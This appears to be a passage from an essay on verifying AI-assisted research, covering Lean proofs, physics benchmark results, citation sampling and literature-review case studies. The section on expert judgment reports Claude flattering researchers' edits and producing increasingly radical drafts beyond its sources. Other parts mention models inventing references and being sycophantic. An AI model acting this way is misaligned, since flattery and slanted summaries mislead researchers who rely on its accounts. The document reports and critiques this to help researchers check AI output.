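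Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean would have caught a sign error that broke the argument, because it accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Without Lean code, a mathematician has to find such errors by reading. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that an earlier set of specialized proofs is hard to verify without expert review.

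Lean shows that a proof establishes the formal statement written in the code. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone might write it in Lean as

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

This statement is false, because Lean's ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone trying to prove it would soon notice the mistake, since Lean would reject every attempt. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If a faulty definition describes objects that cannot exist, Lean will accept a trivial proof that all of them have whatever property the author wants.

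Lean code may also cover less than the paper. OpenAI supplied code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. In December 2026, Lean accepted OpenAI's proof of a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accompanying manuscripts also state that infinitely many exist.

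Comparing the formal statement with the paper is usually easy for an expert, but not always. The company Axiom Math used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file with the formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that determine what the statement means. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. It considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, which is reasonable because an error in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

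The check can also require more than an ordinary computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Individual researchers can now use the method for an ordinary paper. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results. The model can do the laborious translation into Lean, because Lean will reject a faulty proof.

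Tests give weaker assurance for code. Suppose a model writes a script to compare how long participants in the lamp trial took to fall asleep, and the script treats missing values as zero minutes. The script will pass every test that uses complete data. But if a third of the participants stopped using the bright lamp and recorded no times, the lamp will look very effective in the real analysis. Adding missing values to the test data would expose this error, but no test of the script can show whether the researcher should have left those participants out of the analysis.

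### Calculations with known answers

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The physicists had the AI agents substitute specific values into their formulas and return numbers, so that the answers would be easy to check and hard to guess. Each agent tried every problem once with web search and once without.

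| Model | Solved with web search, of 50 | Solved without it, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. Its score comes from a single run of 50 problems, so the 95% interval for its success rate is about 89% to nearly 100%.

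Astra at first seemed to fail several more problems. When the physicists consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. Checking a model against known answers is therefore reliable only if those answers are correct. The scoring could also miss an error shared by the expert and the model, since nobody has a reason to recheck a solution when the two agree. Such shared errors are possible because some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems.

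Some of the other models' errors are consistent with the pull toward familiar text. Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper online and used its starting data instead of the data in the prompt, a mistake it didn't make without web search. Gemini and GLM used a published paper's five-dimensional formulas for a problem in four-dimensional spacetime. A careless student might make the same mistakes, so these cases don't prove that next-token prediction caused them.

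In real research, nobody knows the answer in advance, but a researcher can ask an agent to reproduce a published result before changing the conditions. This would catch many programming errors, but not the mistake with the five-dimensional formulas, because those give the right answer in the published case. To catch that mistake, the researcher would need to check the new case itself, for instance by rederiving the equations for four dimensions.

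### Quotations and citations

Checking a citation can involve finding out whether the article exists, contains the quotation, supports the claim, and is sound. Software can do much of the first two checks for a whole reference list. The third requires reading, as the study of 102 articles showed when Codex quoted accurately from articles it had misclassified.

An article can be unsound even if the model reports it perfectly. The AI Incident Database describes a test in which Weikuan Gu's team asked ChatGPT, running the older GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases but advised caution in only three. Readers who didn't open the papers could easily have missed the retractions. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* covers another retracted paper, which other authors had cited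 hundreds of times. An exact quotation from that paper would pass every check except the one for soundness.

Reading every source takes time, so researchers may be tempted to check a sample. Suppose 5 of 100 citations are wrong and a researcher checks n of them at random. The researcher finds none of the errors if all five are among the 100 − n unchecked citations, so the chance of finding at least one is

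1 − C(100 − n, 5)/C(100, 5)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For n = 12, this is

1 − (88 × 87 × 86 × 85 × 84)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.48

The table gives the chance of finding at least one error for other sample sizes and numbers of errors.

| Wrong citations, of 100 | Check 10 | Check 12 | Check 15 | Check 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 15% | 45% |
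| 5 | 42% | 48% | 56% | 95% |
| 20 | 90% | 94% | 97% | over 99% |

Checking 10% to 15% of citations would therefore expose a very bad list but would miss all the errors in a list with five about half the time. If 12 checks find nothing wrong, the list could still contain as many as 20 errors, since a list with 20 errors would pass about 6% of the time. These figures hold only if the researcher recognizes every wrong citation in the sample. If the researcher overlooks 20% of the wrong citations, the chance of catching at least one of the five errors with 12 checks falls from 48% to 40%.

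Finding one error doesn't correct the others. If each citation takes five minutes to check, 12 take an hour, 45 take almost four hours and all 100 take more than eight. A researcher with one hour would do better to start with the citations that matter most. If the main conclusion depends on eight of them, checking all eight takes 40 minutes, whereas a random sample of 12 would include only about one of the eight on average. The remaining 20 minutes are enough to check four of the other citations at random, and any error among those would be a reason to check the whole list.

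### Whether researchers check and readers notice

Evidence about how researchers check AI output is thin. For *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight researchers who used AI in their writing, four of them in computer science. The interviewees said they compared the models' output with the original papers after each stage of finding, summarizing and drafting. One biologist who used the models daily said of their output, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't."

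Eight people's accounts of their own habits can't show how common checking is, and the invented references in published papers show that some authors don't check or that their checks fail. The interviews are more useful for showing where checking fails. The researchers spread their work over several chats and tools and had no lasting record of what they had verified. When a model revised a paragraph, it sometimes changed the meaning or moved a citation to a different claim, so a citation that was correct in the first draft could be wrong in the last. The biologist also described pasting titles into Google Scholar, which is no longer a safe test because some invented references now have entries there.

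Readers are unlikely to make up for this by recognizing AI-written summaries. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts of machine-learning papers to 69 people with relevant expertise and asked 33 of them to guess whether each abstract was written by a person, written by a model, or written by a person and edited by a model. These 33 participants were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared with 33% for random guessing. They identified only 3 of the 33 abstracts written entirely by a model. One participant thought "a well educated researcher" had written an AI-written abstract, and others took missing results or awkward phrasing in human abstracts as signs of AI.

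The abstracts came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the result doesn't depend on the polished writing of the latest systems. When participants knew how each abstract had been written, they gave the edited ones an average trust rating of 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.78 for the human-written ones and 0.54 for the fully generated ones. They judged the abstracts without seeing the papers, as readers of a literature review usually do, so these ratings measure how trustworthy the text seemed.

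### When only an expert can judge

A literature review can misrepresent a field even if every sentence in it is accurate. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) compares six versions of a review on changes in food systems, a subject the researchers knew well. Claude wrote one version from papers it chose itself and another from papers the researchers chose, both from the same collection of 280. Claude had picked only 20% of the papers the researchers picked. The first review was mainstream and politically neutral, while the second was critical and attentive to power, though nobody had asked for either perspective.

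The researchers rewrote more than half of the second review and asked Claude to compare the versions and improve them. Claude praised their edits and produced increasingly radical drafts, one of which suggested that real change might require land occupations and food riots. It also introduced themes hardly present in the papers. Lahlou noticed because the text went beyond what he believed, and he asked Claude to tone it down. A newcomer to the field might have thought the radical draft reflected the evidence.

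Lahlou and colleagues blame the low overlap on models' preference for mainstream work. They may be right, but two groups of human experts might also have chosen quite different papers, and the study didn't test this. It also covered a single case, which the researchers judged themselves. Their more general point doesn't depend on these details. They argue that a researcher needs the kind of knowledge that comes from reading the literature to notice what a review has left out or slanted, and this reading is the work the model was supposed to save. They often had to return to the original papers, which reduced the time they saved.

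Choosing what to study is also hard to check. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) is optimistic about automating science but thinks people are better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents for new physics problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. The agents were also poor at replacing a problem that proved too hard with a simpler one that was equally interesting. The physicists stress that they could not quantify these impressions. OpenAI's results on famous problems don't contradict the impressions, because people had already decided that those problems were worth solving.

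A correct proof doesn't show that the research was conducted properly. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), the mathematician Fournier-Facio argues that OpenAI should meet the same academic standards as other researchers. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and met the usual standards. Lean can be used to check that the results are correct, but not that OpenAI met those standards.

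### Practical rules

When asking a model about a set of papers, researchers should request a table of claims before any prose. Each row should contain one claim, an exact quotation that supports it, the page number, and the study's design, population, comparison and duration. The study details are included because summaries often omit them. Software can then search the papers for every quotation, leaving the researcher more time to judge whether the quotations support the claims. The researchers Nogueira and colleagues interviewed also preferred structured output, and one valued NotebookLM because it links to the relevant place in a paper.

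The prompt should let the model leave a cell blank and should state that a wrong entry is worse than a missing one, because stating the penalty for errors improved models' scores on SimpleQA.

Researchers should ask neutral questions that don't reveal their own hypothesis, because models in AISI's experiment were much less sycophantic when responding to questions than to statements. The experience of Lahlou and colleagues suggests asking for criticism in a new conversation, since a long one accumulates hints about what the user wants.

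A summary can be one-sided even if each of its statements passes a check. The researcher should therefore separately ask the model for the strongest study that contradicts the emerging conclusion, and for any trials that found no effect. The model may invent a contrary study or present a weak one as strong, so the prompt should accept "none found" as an answer, and the researcher should read any study the model names. If the model finds none, that is weak evidence that none exists, especially if the search couldn't reach subscription journals.

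Agreement among several models is only weak confirmation, because models often make the same mistakes. A researcher can instead give a second model the source article and the first model's claim, and ask which words in the article support the claim and which count against it. This check depends more on the article and less on what both models learned in training. The second model can still misread the article, so a person should check the claims that matter most.

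The final check should come after the last round of AI editing, because a revision can alter a claim that the researcher has already verified. A table of claims can record who compared each one with its source and when, so that coauthors can see which claims nobody has checked.
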